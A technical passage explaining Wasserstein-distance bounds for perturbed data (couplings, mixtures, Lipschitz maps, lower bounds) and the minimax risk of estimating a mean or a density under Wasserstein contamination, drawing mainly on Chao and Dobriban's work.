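The simplest perturbation adds a constant vector, X′ = X + δ. Every observation moves by ‖δ‖, so the Wasserstein distance is at most ‖δ‖ for every order r. Chao and Dobriban use two such shifts, both of Euclidean length ρ. One moves a single coordinate by ρ, and the other moves each of the d coordinates by ρ/√d.

For a general map X′ = T(X), the bound is the r-th root of the average of ‖T(X) − X‖ʳ. For r = 2, stretching X away from its mean m, so that X′ = X + ψ(X − m), gives a bound of |ψ| × √tr(Σ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of X. In one simulation, Σ is diagonal with entries 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so its trace is 1 and a stretch with ψ = ρ gives a bound of ρ, the largest distance allowed.

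A recipe can also use the whole budget on a few observations. Chao and Dobriban lower the k smallest of n numbers by ρ√(n/k) and leave the others unchanged. An observation has probability k/n of being among the k smallest, so the average squared move is (k/n) × ρ²(n/k) = ρ². With n = 50, the recipe can move half the sample by 1.41ρ (k = 25) or a single observation by 7.07ρ (k = 1).

Additive noise, X′ = X + Z, moves the distribution by at most (E‖Z‖ʳ)^(1/r) in r-Wasserstein distance. If the noise has mean zero and standard deviation s in each of d coordinates, this bound is s√d for r = 2.

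### Mixing in another distribution

Suppose that a fraction ε of the data comes from another distribution Q, so that P′ = (1 − ε)P + εQ. To couple P with P′, draw X from P together with a partner Y from Q, using an optimal coupling of P and Q. Then set X′ = Y with probability ε and X′ = X otherwise. Only a fraction ε of the mass moves, so

W_r(P, P′) ≤ ε^(1/r) × W_r(P, Q).

Chen and Paschalidis prove that the bound is exact for r = 1. The same construction, started from Q, gives W_1(P′, Q) ≤ (1 − ε)W_1(P, Q). The two upper bounds add up to W_1(P, Q), and by the triangle inequality the two distances add up to at least W_1(P, Q), so both bounds hold with equality. They state the theorem for any cost function, but the proof needs a cost that satisfies the triangle inequality, which squared distance does not. In one of their examples, P gives equal weight to the ten points 0.1, 0.2, …, 1.0, and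 Q puts half its mass at 1 and half at 2. Then W_1(P, Q) = 0.95, so with ε = 0.2 the mixture P′ lies 0.19 from P and 0.76 from Q.

For r = 2 the bound is exact when P and Q are point masses, but usually not otherwise. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1 and Q uniform between 1 and 2, with ε = 0.5. The mixture is uniform between 0 and 2, and the optimal map doubles every point, which gives W_2 = √(1/3) ≈ 0.58. The mixture bound is √0.5 × 1 ≈ 0.71. It is larger because it comes from a coupling that moves half the mass a full unit, while the optimal map moves each point x only a distance x.

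If Q can lie anywhere, W_r(P, Q) can be arbitrarily large and the bound is useless. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld (2024), in *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance*, avoid this by letting the transport leave out a fraction ε of the mass.

### Bounds from total variation and KL divergence

When the data are bounded, an analyst can bound the distance without knowing anything about Q. The earlier inequality W_1 ≤ Δ × TV, where Δ is the largest distance between two outcomes, extends to every order as W_r ≤ Δ × TV^(1/r). Chewi and colleagues give this bound and a version for unbounded data, which weights the difference between the two densities by the r-th power of the distance from a chosen centre. In the earlier brightness example, where Δ = 3 and TV = 0.2, the bound on W_2 is 3 × √0.2 ≈ 1.34. The direct coupling gives exactly this value, while the true distance is 1.

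KL divergence also bounds the Wasserstein distance if the clean distribution is concentrated enough. Suppose P has density exp(−V), where the second derivative of V is at least κ > 0 in every direction. Then W_2(P, P′) ≤ √(2 KL(P′‖P)/κ), an inequality that Chao and Dobriban credit to Michel Talagrand and to Felix Otto and Cédric Villani. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, κ is 1/σ². If σ = 10 and the mean shifts by 1, the KL divergence is 0.005 and the bound is √(0.01/0.01) = 1, which equals the true distance.

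### Passing data through a function

Analysts usually transform raw data before using it. If the transformation f is L-Lipschitz, meaning that ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, then it increases the Wasserstein distance by at most a factor of L. Applying f to both points in each pair of an optimal coupling of P and P′ gives a coupling of the output distributions, and the distance within each pair grows by at most a factor of L. The W_r distance between the output distributions is therefore at most L × W_r(P, P′).

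The earlier scanner brightens each of an image's d numbers by one level, which gave a large Euclidean distance of √d, about 1,774. The average of the d numbers is a Lipschitz function with L = 1/√d, so average brightness can change by at most (1/√d) · √d = 1 level, and it changes by exactly that amount.

Functions that are not Lipschitz can magnify small errors. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) models a worker's best wage offer as a function of luck and the worker's access to job offers. To compare two populations, it couples their levels of access and gives each matched pair the same luck. This lets it bound the error in predicted top wages in terms of the error in the estimated distribution of access. The bound weakens when wages depend on access raised to a power between 0 and 1, because the slope of such a function is infinite at zero. Taking a square root, for example,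 turns an error of 0.01 at zero into an error of 0.1.

The rule also covers statistics computed from a whole sample. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) considers any statistic that changes by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between two samples' empirical distributions. For any sample size n, the distribution of such a statistic on perturbed samples lies within L × W_r(P, P′) of its distribution on clean samples. For the sample mean, L is 1, so perturbing each observation independently by at most ρ moves its distribution by at most ρ.

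The smallest observation is less stable. Chao and Dobriban show that if one coupling of the clean and perturbed samples moves every observation by at most ρ in root mean square, then the smallest observation, the second smallest and so on each move by at most √n × ρ. Lowering only the smallest observation, by √n × ρ, attains this bound. The coupling must be of the whole samples, not of each observation separately. If the perturbed sample repeated a single clean draw n times, each entry would have the clean distribution, but the minimum would not be distributed like the clean minimum.

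### Perturbations in several steps

The triangle inequality bounds the combined effect of successive perturbations. Chewi and colleagues prove it with a gluing argument. They take an optimal coupling of P with an intermediate distribution R, and another of R with P′. They draw a point from R, then draw its partner in P from the first coupling and its partner in P′ from the second, which gives a joint distribution of the three points. The distance between the two partners is at most the sum of their distances to the point from R, and averaging gives W_r(P, P′) ≤ W_r(P, R) + W_r(R, P′).

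For example, let the clean readings follow a standard normal distribution, N(0, 1). Shift them by 0.3, then add independent N(0, 0.25) noise, which has standard deviation 0.5. Pairing each clean reading with its perturbed version gives an upper bound of √(0.09 + 0.25) ≈ 0.58 on the 2-Wasserstein distance. The exact distances for the two steps are 0.3 and 0.118, so the triangle inequality gives a tighter bound of 0.418. The formula for normal distributions gives the exact distance, √(0.3² + 0.118²) ≈ 0.32.

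Adding independent noise with the same law to two distributions never increases the Wasserstein distance between them. *Stationary Covariance Regime for Affine Stochastic Covariance Models in Hilbert Spaces* (2022) proves this for W_2 by adding the same draw of the noise to both variables in a coupling, which leaves every difference X − X′ unchanged. The distance can also shrink. For example, the W_2 distance between N(0, 1) and N(0, 4) is 1, but it falls to √5 − √2 ≈ 0.82 after each receives independent N(0, 1) noise.

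### How loose a natural coupling can be

In the noise step above, the obvious coupling, which pairs each reading with its noisy version, is far from optimal. Adding independent N(0, 0.25) noise to N(0, 1) moves readings by 0.5 in root mean square. But the result is N(0, 1.25), and the optimal coupling stretches every reading by a factor of √1.25, so W_2 = √1.25 − 1 ≈ 0.118. The ratio between the two values grows as the noise shrinks, because noise with standard deviation s moves readings by s in root mean square, while W_2 is about s²/2. At s = 0.1, W_2 is only about 0.005.

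Replacing X by −X gives an even looser bound. For X ~ N(0, 1), the average squared move is E[(2X)²] = 4, so this coupling gives an upper bound of 2 on the W₂ distance. The actual distance is 0 because −X has the same distribution as X.

In a less obvious case from Chao and Dobriban's simulations, all n observations move together by a multiple of the gap between the sample mean and the true mean, with the multiple set so that the transport cost is exactly ρ per observation. For n = 10, ρ = 1 and a covariance matrix with trace 1, each perturbed observation, taken alone, is still normal with the right mean, and its W_2 distance from a clean one is only 0.62, below the cost of 1. When the ten observations are treated as one long vector, the cost is √10 × ρ, which equals the W_2 distance between the perturbed and clean datasets.

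Independent pairing is the easiest coupling to write down but usually a poor one, as Biswas and Mackey (2021) show in *Bounding Wasserstein distance with couplings*. They study Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples from a distribution by running a random process that settles into it. Versions that need less computation settle into a slightly wrong distribution. To bound this error, Biswas and Mackey run the exact and approximate processes side by side with the same random numbers and average the r-th power of the distance between them. Once both processes have settled, the r-th root of this average is, up to sampling error, an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance between their limiting distributions.

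One test compared two normal distributions in 100 dimensions, one with independent coordinates and one whose neighbouring coordinates have correlation 0.5. The true distance, from the formula for normal distributions, is about 3.7, while independent pairing gives √200 ≈ 14.1. Five pairs of linked processes, each run for up to 1,000 steps, gave a bound well below 14.1. They also did better than the common approach of drawing 1,000 points from each distribution and computing the distance between the samples. In higher dimensions, only the linked processes still gave an informative bound. Further experiments applied the method to Bayesian regressions with up to 50,000 dimensions, where the true distance is unknown.

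### When the bound is exact

When r = 2 and the perturbation is a map X′ = T(X), Brenier's theorem implies, under its conditions, that the root-mean-square distance between X and X′ equals W_2 only if T is the gradient of a convex function. This is the test already used on the two scanners.

A shift passes the test, since x + δ is the gradient of ½‖x‖² + ⟨δ, x⟩. The stretch x + ψ(x − m) is the gradient of ½‖x‖² + (ψ/2)‖x − m‖², which is convex as long as ψ ≥ −1. So pulling data towards the mean is exact too, until at ψ = −1 everything collapses onto the mean. Below −1 the map reverses the order of the data, and the bound becomes loose. For N(0, 1):

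| ψ | Standard deviation of X′ | Coupling cost | W_2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The same test works for a recipe that changes only part of the data. Raising every reading above the mean by 0.4 and leaving the rest alone never reverses the order of two readings, so the distance equals the root-mean-square shift, W_2 = 0.4 × √0.5 ≈ 0.28. Lowering those readings by 0.4 instead moves some of them below readings that did not change, so W_2 is smaller than the root-mean-square shift, which is still about 0.28.

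If P has a density, the only optimal coupling is a map, by Brenier's theorem. The coupling of X with X + Z, where Z is independent noise, is not a map because X does not determine X + Z. The upper bound it gives is therefore always strictly larger than the W_2 distance.

### Lower bounds

An upper bound alone cannot show that a perturbation is large. For that we need quantities that every coupling has to respect.

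The gap between the means, which already determined W_1 in the brightness example, gives the lower bound W_r(P, P′) ≥ ‖E X − E X′‖ for every r. This bound is exact when the perturbation is a constant shift. The size of the data gives a second lower bound. The W_r distance from P to a point mass at 0 is (E‖X‖ʳ)^(1/r), because all the mass must move to 0. By the triangle inequality, W_r(P, P′) is at least the absolute difference between this number and the same number for P′. Biswas and Mackey use both bounds.

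Any 1-Lipschitz function f also gives a lower bound on W_r, namely |E f(X) − E f(X′)|, because the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula bounds W_1 below by this difference and W_1 ≤ W_r. In the noise example, f(x) = |x| has averages 0.798 and 0.892, so the distance is at least 0.094 in every order.

Projecting the data onto a single direction is also 1-Lipschitz, and in one dimension, sorting the data gives the distance directly. Chen and Paschalidis describe the "sliced" Wasserstein distance, which averages these one-dimensional distances over all directions. It takes little compute, but in high dimension it can be a very weak lower bound on the full distance. A shift of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions has an average length of about 0.008 along a random direction.

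Putting the means and covariances of any two distributions into the formula for normal distributions gives a lower bound on W_2, called the Gelbrich bound after Matthias Gelbrich, who published it in 1990. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2022) points out that computing the distance itself is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known, while the bound needs only the means and covariances. But the bound can be 0 even when the distributions differ. For example, a variable that equals 1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as N(0, 1), yet the W_2 distance between them is about 0.64.

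Where W_2 falls between these bounds depends on the shape of the clean distribution. If a clean distribution on the line has standard deviation 1 and the perturbation adds independent N(0, 0.25) noise, the Gelbrich bound gives W_2 ≥ 0.118 and the noise coupling gives W_2 ≤ 0.5. Normal data attain the lower bound. If the clean data are coin flips of 1 and −1, W_2 is about 0.48, close to the upper bound, because the clean distribution has no mass between or beyond those two points and nearly all noisy values must be moved back to the point they came from.

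### What closeness guarantees

If W_r(P, P′) ≤ ρ, each lower bound on W_r limits how much the corresponding statistic can change. The means differ by at most ρ. For r = 2, the root mean square also changes by at most ρ, and so does the standard deviation along every direction, by the Gelbrich bound. For example, if E‖X‖² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, then E‖X′‖² lies between 0.25 and 2.25.

A bound on W_1 does not control second moments. For example, moving one observation in 10,000 from 0 to 100 gives a W_1 distance of only 0.01 but raises the second moment by 1.

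By Kantorovich duality, the average of an L-Lipschitz loss changes by at most Lρ. Squared error is not Lipschitz, so this bound does not apply to it. But if the prediction error is an L-Lipschitz function of the data, its root mean square changes by at most Lρ when the perturbed distribution is within W_2 distance ρ of the clean one. With L = 2, ρ = 0.1 and a clean root mean square error of 1, the perturbed root mean square error is at most 1.2, so the perturbed mean squared error is at most 1.44.

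Bounding the difference in higher moments requires an extra assumption. Chewi and colleagues call X sub-exponential if E exp(|X|) ≤ 2. They prove that if X and X′ are both sub-exponential, then for r > 1 their ℓ-th absolute moments differ by at most (C_r ℓ)^ℓ × W_r, where C_r depends only on r. The factor (C_r ℓ)^ℓ grows very fast with ℓ. The assumption also applies to the perturbed variable X′, so an analyst who knows nothing about X′ except its distance from X cannot use the result.

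As Biswas and Mackey stress, a small KL divergence does not guarantee that two distributions have similar means. If 1% of the data comes from Q, so that P′ = 0.99P + 0.01Q, then KL(P‖P′) is at most −log(0.99) ≈ 0.01 however far Q lies from P, and the mean of P′ can be anywhere.

### What closeness does not guarantee

The probability of an event can change completely even when W_r is tiny. If every clean reading is 0.499 and a clinic refers patients whose readings are above 0.5, adding 0.002 to each reading raises the referral rate from 0 to 100%.

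A weaker statement holds if we allow some slack around the threshold. Under an optimal coupling, Markov's inequality says that an observation moves by t or more with probability at most (ρ/t)ʳ. So the perturbed probability of exceeding a threshold c is at most the clean probability of exceeding c − t, plus (ρ/t)ʳ. Suppose clean readings follow N(8, 1), so that 2.3% exceed 10, and W_2 is at most 0.1. With t = 0.5, the perturbed probability of exceeding 10 is at most 6.7% + 4% = 10.7%. An adversary who raises the readings just below 10 to above it can reach about 8%, so a perturbation that changes the mean by no more than 0.1 can more than triple the number of alarms.

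Closeness in W_1 keeps the probabilities of all events uniformly close only if both distributions have regular shapes. *On the Equivalence of Statistical Distances for Isotropic Convex Measures* (2021) assumes that both have mean zero, identity covariance, and densities that satisfy a generalised concavity condition. It bounds the total variation distance by a factor times √d times the square root of a distance that never exceeds W_1. The square root alone turns a distance of 0.0001 into 0.01, before multiplication by the other factors.

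A bound on the W_r distance from the clean distribution keeps the perturbed distribution's r-th moment finite if the clean one's is finite, but it does not control higher moments, so the perturbed tails can be much heavier. For example, suppose Q has a finite second moment and an infinite third absolute moment, and the perturbed distribution is the mixture (1 − ε)N(0, 1) + εQ. As ε goes to zero, so does the W_2 distance between the mixture and N(0, 1), yet the mixture's third absolute moment is infinite for every positive ε.

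Finally, we cannot tell from a small distance which observation changed, as in the earlier example of swapped scanner readings. If a hospital's software attaches each reading to the wrong patient, W_r is 0, but every diagnosis may be wrong.

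## Estimating a mean or a density when every observation is perturbed

Attaching readings to the wrong patients ruins the diagnoses but doesn't change the average reading. A Wasserstein bound on the perturbation is therefore useful to an analyst who only wants a feature of the whole distribution, such as its mean, because it limits how wrong the estimate can be. For some problems, this limit is known exactly.

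Chao and Dobriban derived such limits in a 2023 paper, the source of several perturbations in the previous section, and later revised it as *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination*. The 2023 version uses W_2 with the Euclidean norm, and its upper and lower bounds for density estimation do not match. The revision covers density estimation for every finite order r and every ℓ_q norm, with matching bounds, as Dobriban explains in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance* (2025).

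Let the clean observations X₁, …, X_n be independent draws from a distribution P on ℝ^d with mean θ and coordinate variances that sum to at most dσ². The analyst sees only perturbed observations X′₁, …, X′_n and uses them to estimate θ. The risk of an estimator is the expected squared Euclidean distance between the estimate and θ. The minimax risk is the lowest worst-case risk that any estimator can achieve over an ambiguity set.

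### Three ambiguity sets

Chao and Dobriban define three ambiguity sets of radius ρ, each giving an adversary more freedom than the one before. The adversary may be a person or a faulty machine, and the perturbation may depend on the true θ.

Under a common shift, every observation moves by the same vector δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ. A scanner with a constant calibration error would do this. Under independent perturbations, the observations X′_i are independent draws from a single distribution P′ with W_2(P, P′) ≤ ρ. A scanner that exaggerates contrast would do this, because it changes each image by a different amount, independently of the others. Under coordinated perturbations, the change to one observation may depend on the entire sample, and the only constraint is that each observation moves by at most ρ in root mean square.

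Chao and Dobriban distinguish constant, i.i.d. and joint distribution shifts, in which the perturbations are the same for every observation, independent, or coordinated. Each class includes the one before it, so the minimax risk cannot decrease from one class to the next.

### How far the sample mean can go wrong

Write X̄ for the mean of the clean sample and X̄′ for the mean of the perturbed one. By the triangle inequality,

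√E‖X̄′ − θ‖² ≤ √E‖X̄′ − X̄‖² + √E‖X̄ − θ‖².

The last term is the ordinary sampling error, at most σ√(d/n). The term before it compares two samples, so it is defined only once we couple them. For independent perturbations, we take an optimal coupling of P and P′ and draw n independent pairs (X_i, X′_i) from it. Then X̄′ − X̄ is the average of the n differences X′_i − X_i, each with root mean square length at most ρ. The squared length of an average is at most the average of the squared lengths, so this term is at most ρ, and the risk of the sample mean is at most (ρ + σ√(d/n))².

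The proof does not require the moves to be independent, so the bound also holds for coordinated perturbations, where it is exact. It is larger than necessary for the other two sets. Under a common shift δ, the error is δ plus the sampling error. The sampling error has mean zero, so the cross term vanishes and the risk is at most ρ² + dσ²/n.

Independent perturbations fall in between. Here the adversary has to divide a budget of ρ² between moving all observations in one direction and spreading them out around θ. Suppose the spreading has root mean square size s, which leaves ρ² − s² for the common move. The common move survives averaging in full. The spreading adds to the noise of each observation, and when it points exactly away from θ, the noise grows from σ√d to σ√d + s. The risk is then

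(ρ² − s²) + (σ√d + s)²/n.

The expression is largest at s = σ√d/(n − 1). If ρ is smaller than that, the whole budget goes into spreading. This gives a formula with two regimes, for n ≥ 2:

- (ρ + σ√d)²/n if ρ ≤ σ√d/(n − 1),
- ρ² + dσ²/(n − 1) if ρ is larger.

Chao and Dobriban prove that these values are the exact minimax risks for all three sets and that the sample mean attains them at every ρ, so the analyst does not need to know ρ. For n = 100 readings of a single number with σ = 1, the risks are as follows.

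| ρ | Common shift | Independent | Coordinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 | 0.0110 |
| 0.1 | 0.0200 | 0.0201 | 0.0400 |
| 1 | 1.0100 | 1.0101 | 1.2100 |

The coordinated risk is at most twice the common-shift risk, with equality exactly when ρ equals the sampling error, as in the row for ρ = 0.1. When ρ is much smaller or much larger than the sampling error, coordination helps the adversary little.

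More data cannot remove the ρ² term, because a shifted sample of any size looks just like a clean sample with a different mean. At ρ = 0.1, raising n from 100 to 10,000 lowers the common-shift risk only from 0.02 to 0.0101.

### The most damaging perturbations

To prove the lower bounds, Chao and Dobriban take normal data and construct the perturbations that increase the risk most. They average the risk over a very spread-out prior distribution for θ. An estimator's worst-case risk is at least its average risk, so the lowest achievable average is a lower bound on the minimax risk.

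The worst shift common to all observations has length ρ and a random direction. If the readings are centred on 5, an analyst cannot tell whether θ is 5, or whether θ is 4.9 and the scanner adds 0.1.

The worst coordinated perturbation, already used in the previous section, is

X′_i = X_i + ξ(X̄ − θ), with ξ = ρ√n/(σ√d).

In the example with ρ = 0.1, ξ is 1. If the clean mean X̄ lies 0.08 above θ, the perturbation raises every reading by another 0.08, which doubles the error of the sample mean. The differences between readings stay the same, so the analyst cannot detect the change from the data. For normal data, these differences carry no information about θ, so the analyst is left with X̄′, whose error is 1 + ξ times that of X̄.

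This perturbation requires someone who knows θ and sees every reading before changing any. Calibration faults in a scanner don't arise this way, so 0.02 is the more realistic figure for them, and 0.04 is a guarantee against deliberate manipulation.

The worst independent perturbation follows the division of the budget above:

X′_i = X_i + ζ(X_i − θ) + ψδ,

where δ is a random direction of length 1, ζ is the smaller of ρ/(σ√d) and 1/(n − 1), and ψ² is whatever remains of ρ². With n = 100 and ρ = 0.1, it stretches the data by about 1% and shifts them by 0.0995. Stretching pays first because it adds to noise that already exists: for small ρ it raises the risk by about 2ρσ√d/n, in proportion to ρ, while a shift adds only ρ². A shift soon overtakes it, because stretches of independent readings largely cancel in the average and a shift never does.

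Chao and Dobriban applied these perturbations to normal data in simulations with n = 10 and d = 3, and the measured risk of the sample mean matched the formulas.

### What counts as a coordinated perturbation

The 2023 paper's definition of the coordinated set does not quite support its theorem. It requires only that the marginal distribution of each X′_i lie within W_2 distance ρ of P. The sample from the previous section that repeats one clean draw n times therefore belongs to the set even for ρ = 0. But that sample contains only as much information as one observation, and its mean has a risk of dσ² instead of dσ²/n, which is 1 instead of 0.01 in the running example.

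Under that definition, an adversary with ρ = 0.1 could even repeat one draw whose distance from θ is 10% too large. The risk would then be 1.1² = 1.21, about thirty times the stated minimax risk of 0.04.

The proof of the theorem avoids the problem by starting from a coupling of the perturbed sample with a clean independent sample in which every observation moves by at most ρ in root mean square. The repeated draw has no such coupling. With n = 100 and σ = 1, even the best coupling moves each entry by √1.8 ≈ 1.34 in root mean square, because 100 different readings must all move to the same value.

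As in the previous section's example with ten observations, comparing the distributions one observation at a time understates how far the worst coordinated perturbation moves the data. With ξ = 1, each X′_i has variance 1 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 1.03, so its distribution is only √1.03 − 1 ≈ 0.015 from the clean one, although each observation moves by 0.1 in root mean square. An adversary limited only by these separate distances could make ξ much larger.

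A sound definition therefore limits the transport cost in a coupling with the clean sample. For the sample mean, it is equivalent to require that the W_2 distance between the two whole samples, each treated as one long vector, be at most √n × ρ. Chao and Dobriban use this whole-sample form in their regression theorem. Dobriban describes the revised model as a "joint realization of the original and contaminated data" in which every pair obeys the bound, a requirement that excludes the repeated draw. Dobriban then treats this as equivalent to a Wasserstein bound on each observation. The two agree for independent perturbations, the only kind in the density theorem, because each pair can be coupled optimally and separately.

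### Why outliers call for a median and small shifts do not

The mean's optimality is surprising because the mean is the standard example of a fragile estimator. Under Huber contamination, a single outlier at 1,000 among 100 readings moves it by 10, and a more distant outlier moves it further.

The median handles outliers well. If 99% of the readings come from a normal distribution with mean θ and σ = 1 and the other 1% lie far above it, the median of the mixture is 0.013 above θ. With 10% outliers, it is 0.14 above θ. Moving the outliers even farther away doesn't change these shifts.

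Under a W_2 perturbation, by contrast, the mean is more robust than the median. Suppose a large sample has σ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, and every reading between θ and θ + 0.42 is raised to θ + 0.42. This moves about 16% of the readings, most of them only a short way, so the root-mean-square move over the whole sample is just 0.1. But half of the mass now lies at or above θ + 0.42, and a tiny further perturbation moves the median there. The mean cannot move by more than 0.1 under a perturbation with the same root-mean-square move. In general, perturbing the sample this way moves the median by about 1.96 × ρ^(2/3), which for ρ = 0.001 is almost twenty times ρ. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) requires a robust estimator's error, apart from sampling noise, to grow at most in proportion to the size of the perturbation. Under W_2, the mean meets this requirement but the median does not.

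With outliers, the best possible error also has a floor that more data cannot lower. In *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, Peng and Neykov (2026) let an adversary corrupt a fraction ε of a normal sample, for any ε below one half. Up to constant factors, the floor on the squared error is σ²ε² log(e/(1 − 2ε)). The logarithm is 1.2 at ε = 0.1 and 4.9 at ε = 0.49, so it raises the floor only slowly, even when nearly half the data are corrupt. If θ is unrestricted, the other part of the risk is of order dσ²/((1 − 2ε)n), as if the sample size were (1 − 2ε)n.

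Normal tails help here because an analyst can recognise distant points as suspicious. If P is known only to have finite variance, a fraction ε of genuine readings may lie at a distance of σ/√ε from the mean, and the mean differs by σ√ε depending on whether those readings are genuine or corrupt. At ε = 0.01 this difference is 0.1σ, compared with about 0.01σ for normal data. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) restates the known result that some estimators come within a constant factor of the best possible error for this class. The median-of-means estimator splits the sample into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, so a few outliers can spoil only a few groups.

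How well the mean performs also depends on the order r. A W_1 bound of ρ = 0.1 allows each reading to jump by 1,000 with probability 0.0001. In a sample of 100, such a jump occurs about 1% of the time and moves the mean by 10, which adds about 1 to the expected squared error. Rarer, longer jumps can increase the error without limit. A W_2 bound of 0.1 rules out these outliers, since the jumps of 1,000 already make the root-mean-square perturbation 10. For W_1 perturbations, Liu and Loh (2022), whose work Chao and Dobriban discuss, fitted a Wasserstein GAN to the data and took the estimate from its generator, which attains the optimal rate.

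### Uniform data

The theorem about the mean covers normal data and data whose distribution is unknown apart from its variance. If the analyst knows that the clean distribution has another shape, a better estimator may exist. Chao and Dobriban study the uniform distribution on the interval from θ − ½ to θ + ½. Without perturbations, the best estimator is the midrange, the average of the smallest and largest observations. Its risk is 1/[2(n + 1)(n + 2)], while the risk of the sample mean is 1/(12n). For n = 100, these risks are about 0.00005 and 0.0008.

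A common shift of δ moves the midrange by exactly δ, so the midrange remains optimal, with ρ² added to its risk. Other perturbations can do more damage because the midrange depends on only two observations. As the previous section showed, a coordinated perturbation can use its whole budget to move the smallest observation by ρ√n. This gives an upper bound on the risk of (ρ√n + 1/√(2(n + 1)(n + 2)))² for the midrange, compared with (ρ + 1/√(12n))² for the mean.

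The table lists both for n = 100, together with a lower bound that holds for every estimator, even when the perturbations are independent. All entries are in units of 0.0001.

| ρ | Midrange, at most | Mean, at most | Any estimator, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 0.63 | 8.4 | 0.49 |
| 0.001 | 2.9 | 8.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 114 | 15 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 10,140 | 166 | 100 |

Chao and Dobriban therefore use the midrange for small ρ and the mean for large ρ. For n = 100, the two upper bounds cross at ρ ≈ 0.0024. Unlike with normal data, the analyst needs some idea of ρ to choose an estimator.

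The lower bound needed a new argument. The usual one is to find two clean distributions that an adversary can make identical. Uniform distributions centred at θ − ρ and θ + ρ are both at distance ρ from the uniform distribution centred at θ, so an adversary can turn either one into that distribution, and no estimator can then tell the two centres apart. For n = 100 and ρ = 0.01, this gives a lower bound of only 0.00005 on the risk, compared with 0.00029 in the table.

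The better bound comes from smoothing the sharp edges of the uniform distribution, which make θ easy to locate. The adversary can replace them with normal-shaped tails. If this affects a fraction τ of the mass at each end, that mass moves a distance of order τ, so W_2² is about 0.139 × τ³. The Fisher information, which measures how much one observation reveals about θ, falls from infinity to π/τ. By the Cramér–Rao inequality, an unbiased estimator has a variance of at least 1 over the total information, so the risk is at least τ/(πn). With ρ = 0.01, the adversary can use τ up to about 0.09. In terms of ρ, the bound is 0.614 × ρ^(2/3)/n.

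For ρ between roughly n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), the upper and lower bounds still differ by more than a constant factor. Chao and Dobriban conjecture that a compromise does better there. It averages the k-th smallest and k-th largest observations, with k of order ρ^(4/3) × n², and would have a risk of order ρ^(4/3). The conjecture can hold for only part of the range, because once ρ exceeds about n^(−3/4), this k is larger than half the sample and the conjectured risk is larger than the 1/n that the plain mean achieves.

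### Estimating a density at a point

Suppose the analyst wants to estimate the clean density f at a fixed point x₀, for example how common a particular brightness is. The observations are independent draws from a perturbed density f̃ with W_r(f, f̃) ≤ ρ. Some smoothness assumption is needed, because f could otherwise have a spike at x₀ too narrow for the sample to reveal. The standard assumption is Hölder smoothness of order s, which means that f has derivatives up to order l, the largest whole number below s, and the l-th derivative changes by at most L × ‖x − y‖^(s−l) between any two points x and y. Dobriban requires f̃ to be smooth as well, possibly with different constants.

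A kernel density estimator counts the observations near x₀, giving less weight to those further away:

f̂(x₀) = (1/(n hᵈ)) Σ K((X′_i − x₀)/h).

Here K is a fixed smooth bump, and the bandwidth h sets the width of the window. A wider window blurs the density more, which causes a bias of order hˢ, but it also contains more observations, which reduces the variance, of order 1/(n hᵈ). Without perturbations, the best choice of h gives a squared error of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), and no estimator has a better rate.

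A perturbation adds a second bias by moving mass into or out of the window. In 2023, Chao and Dobriban bounded this bias for d = 1 and r = 2 using the kernel's Lipschitz property. The weight that the estimator gives an observation changes with the observation's position at a rate of at most order 1/h², so the bias is at most of order ρ/h². This assumes that every observation is where the kernel is steepest, but the kernel is flat outside the window, and only a fraction of about h of the observations lie inside it. An adversary who uses the whole budget on those observations can move each of them by about ρ/√h, which changes the estimated density by about ρ/h^(3/2).

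The revised proof makes this precise. It uses the optimal transport map T from f to f̃, which exists for r > 1 by the result of Gangbo and McCann for ℓ_q norms with q strictly between 1 and infinity; limiting arguments and duality cover the remaining cases. Each point y slides along the straight line to T(y), and the change in kernel weight is the slope of the kernel added up along the way. Hölder's inequality separates the size of the slope from the distance moved, and the distance contributes at most ρ. As long as the density of the sliding mass stays bounded, the slope counts only in proportion to the volume of the window. The bias is then of order ρ/h^(1+d/r), and setting it equal to hˢ gives the bandwidth and the rate. The minimax risk is of order

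max{ n^(−2s/(2s+d)), ρ^(2s/(s+1+d/r)) },

for ρ ≤ 1 and all finite r ≥ 1. The choice of ℓ_q norm affects only the constants. A kernel estimator attains the rate with a bandwidth of order max{ n^(−1/(2s+d)), ρ^(1/(s+1+d/r)) }.

The lower bound uses two densities that differ by a small bump at x₀, with width h and height about hˢ, the tallest that the smoothness allows. If an adversary can hide the bump with a perturbation of W_2 size ρ, every estimator must make an error of order hˢ. The 2023 paper bounded the size needed with the inequality that relates W_2 to KL divergence, which gives about h^(s+1/2). This bound is too large because it does not depend on how far the mass moves. The mass in the window has to move only about h^(s+1) to flatten the bump, so a W_2 size of about h^(s+3/2) is enough, and an adversary with the same ρ can hide a larger bump.

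Dobriban proves this with the Benamou–Brenier formula, which expresses the Wasserstein distance as the least effort needed to make one density flow into the other over time. Any such flow gives an upper bound on the distance, just as any coupling does.

For d = 1, r = 2 and s = 2, the part of the risk that depends on ρ has changed as follows (constants omitted).

| Result | Power of ρ | Value at ρ = 0.01 |
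| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 lower bound | 8/5 | 0.0006 |
| 2023 upper bound | 1 | 0.01 |
| Revised rate | 8/7 | 0.005 |

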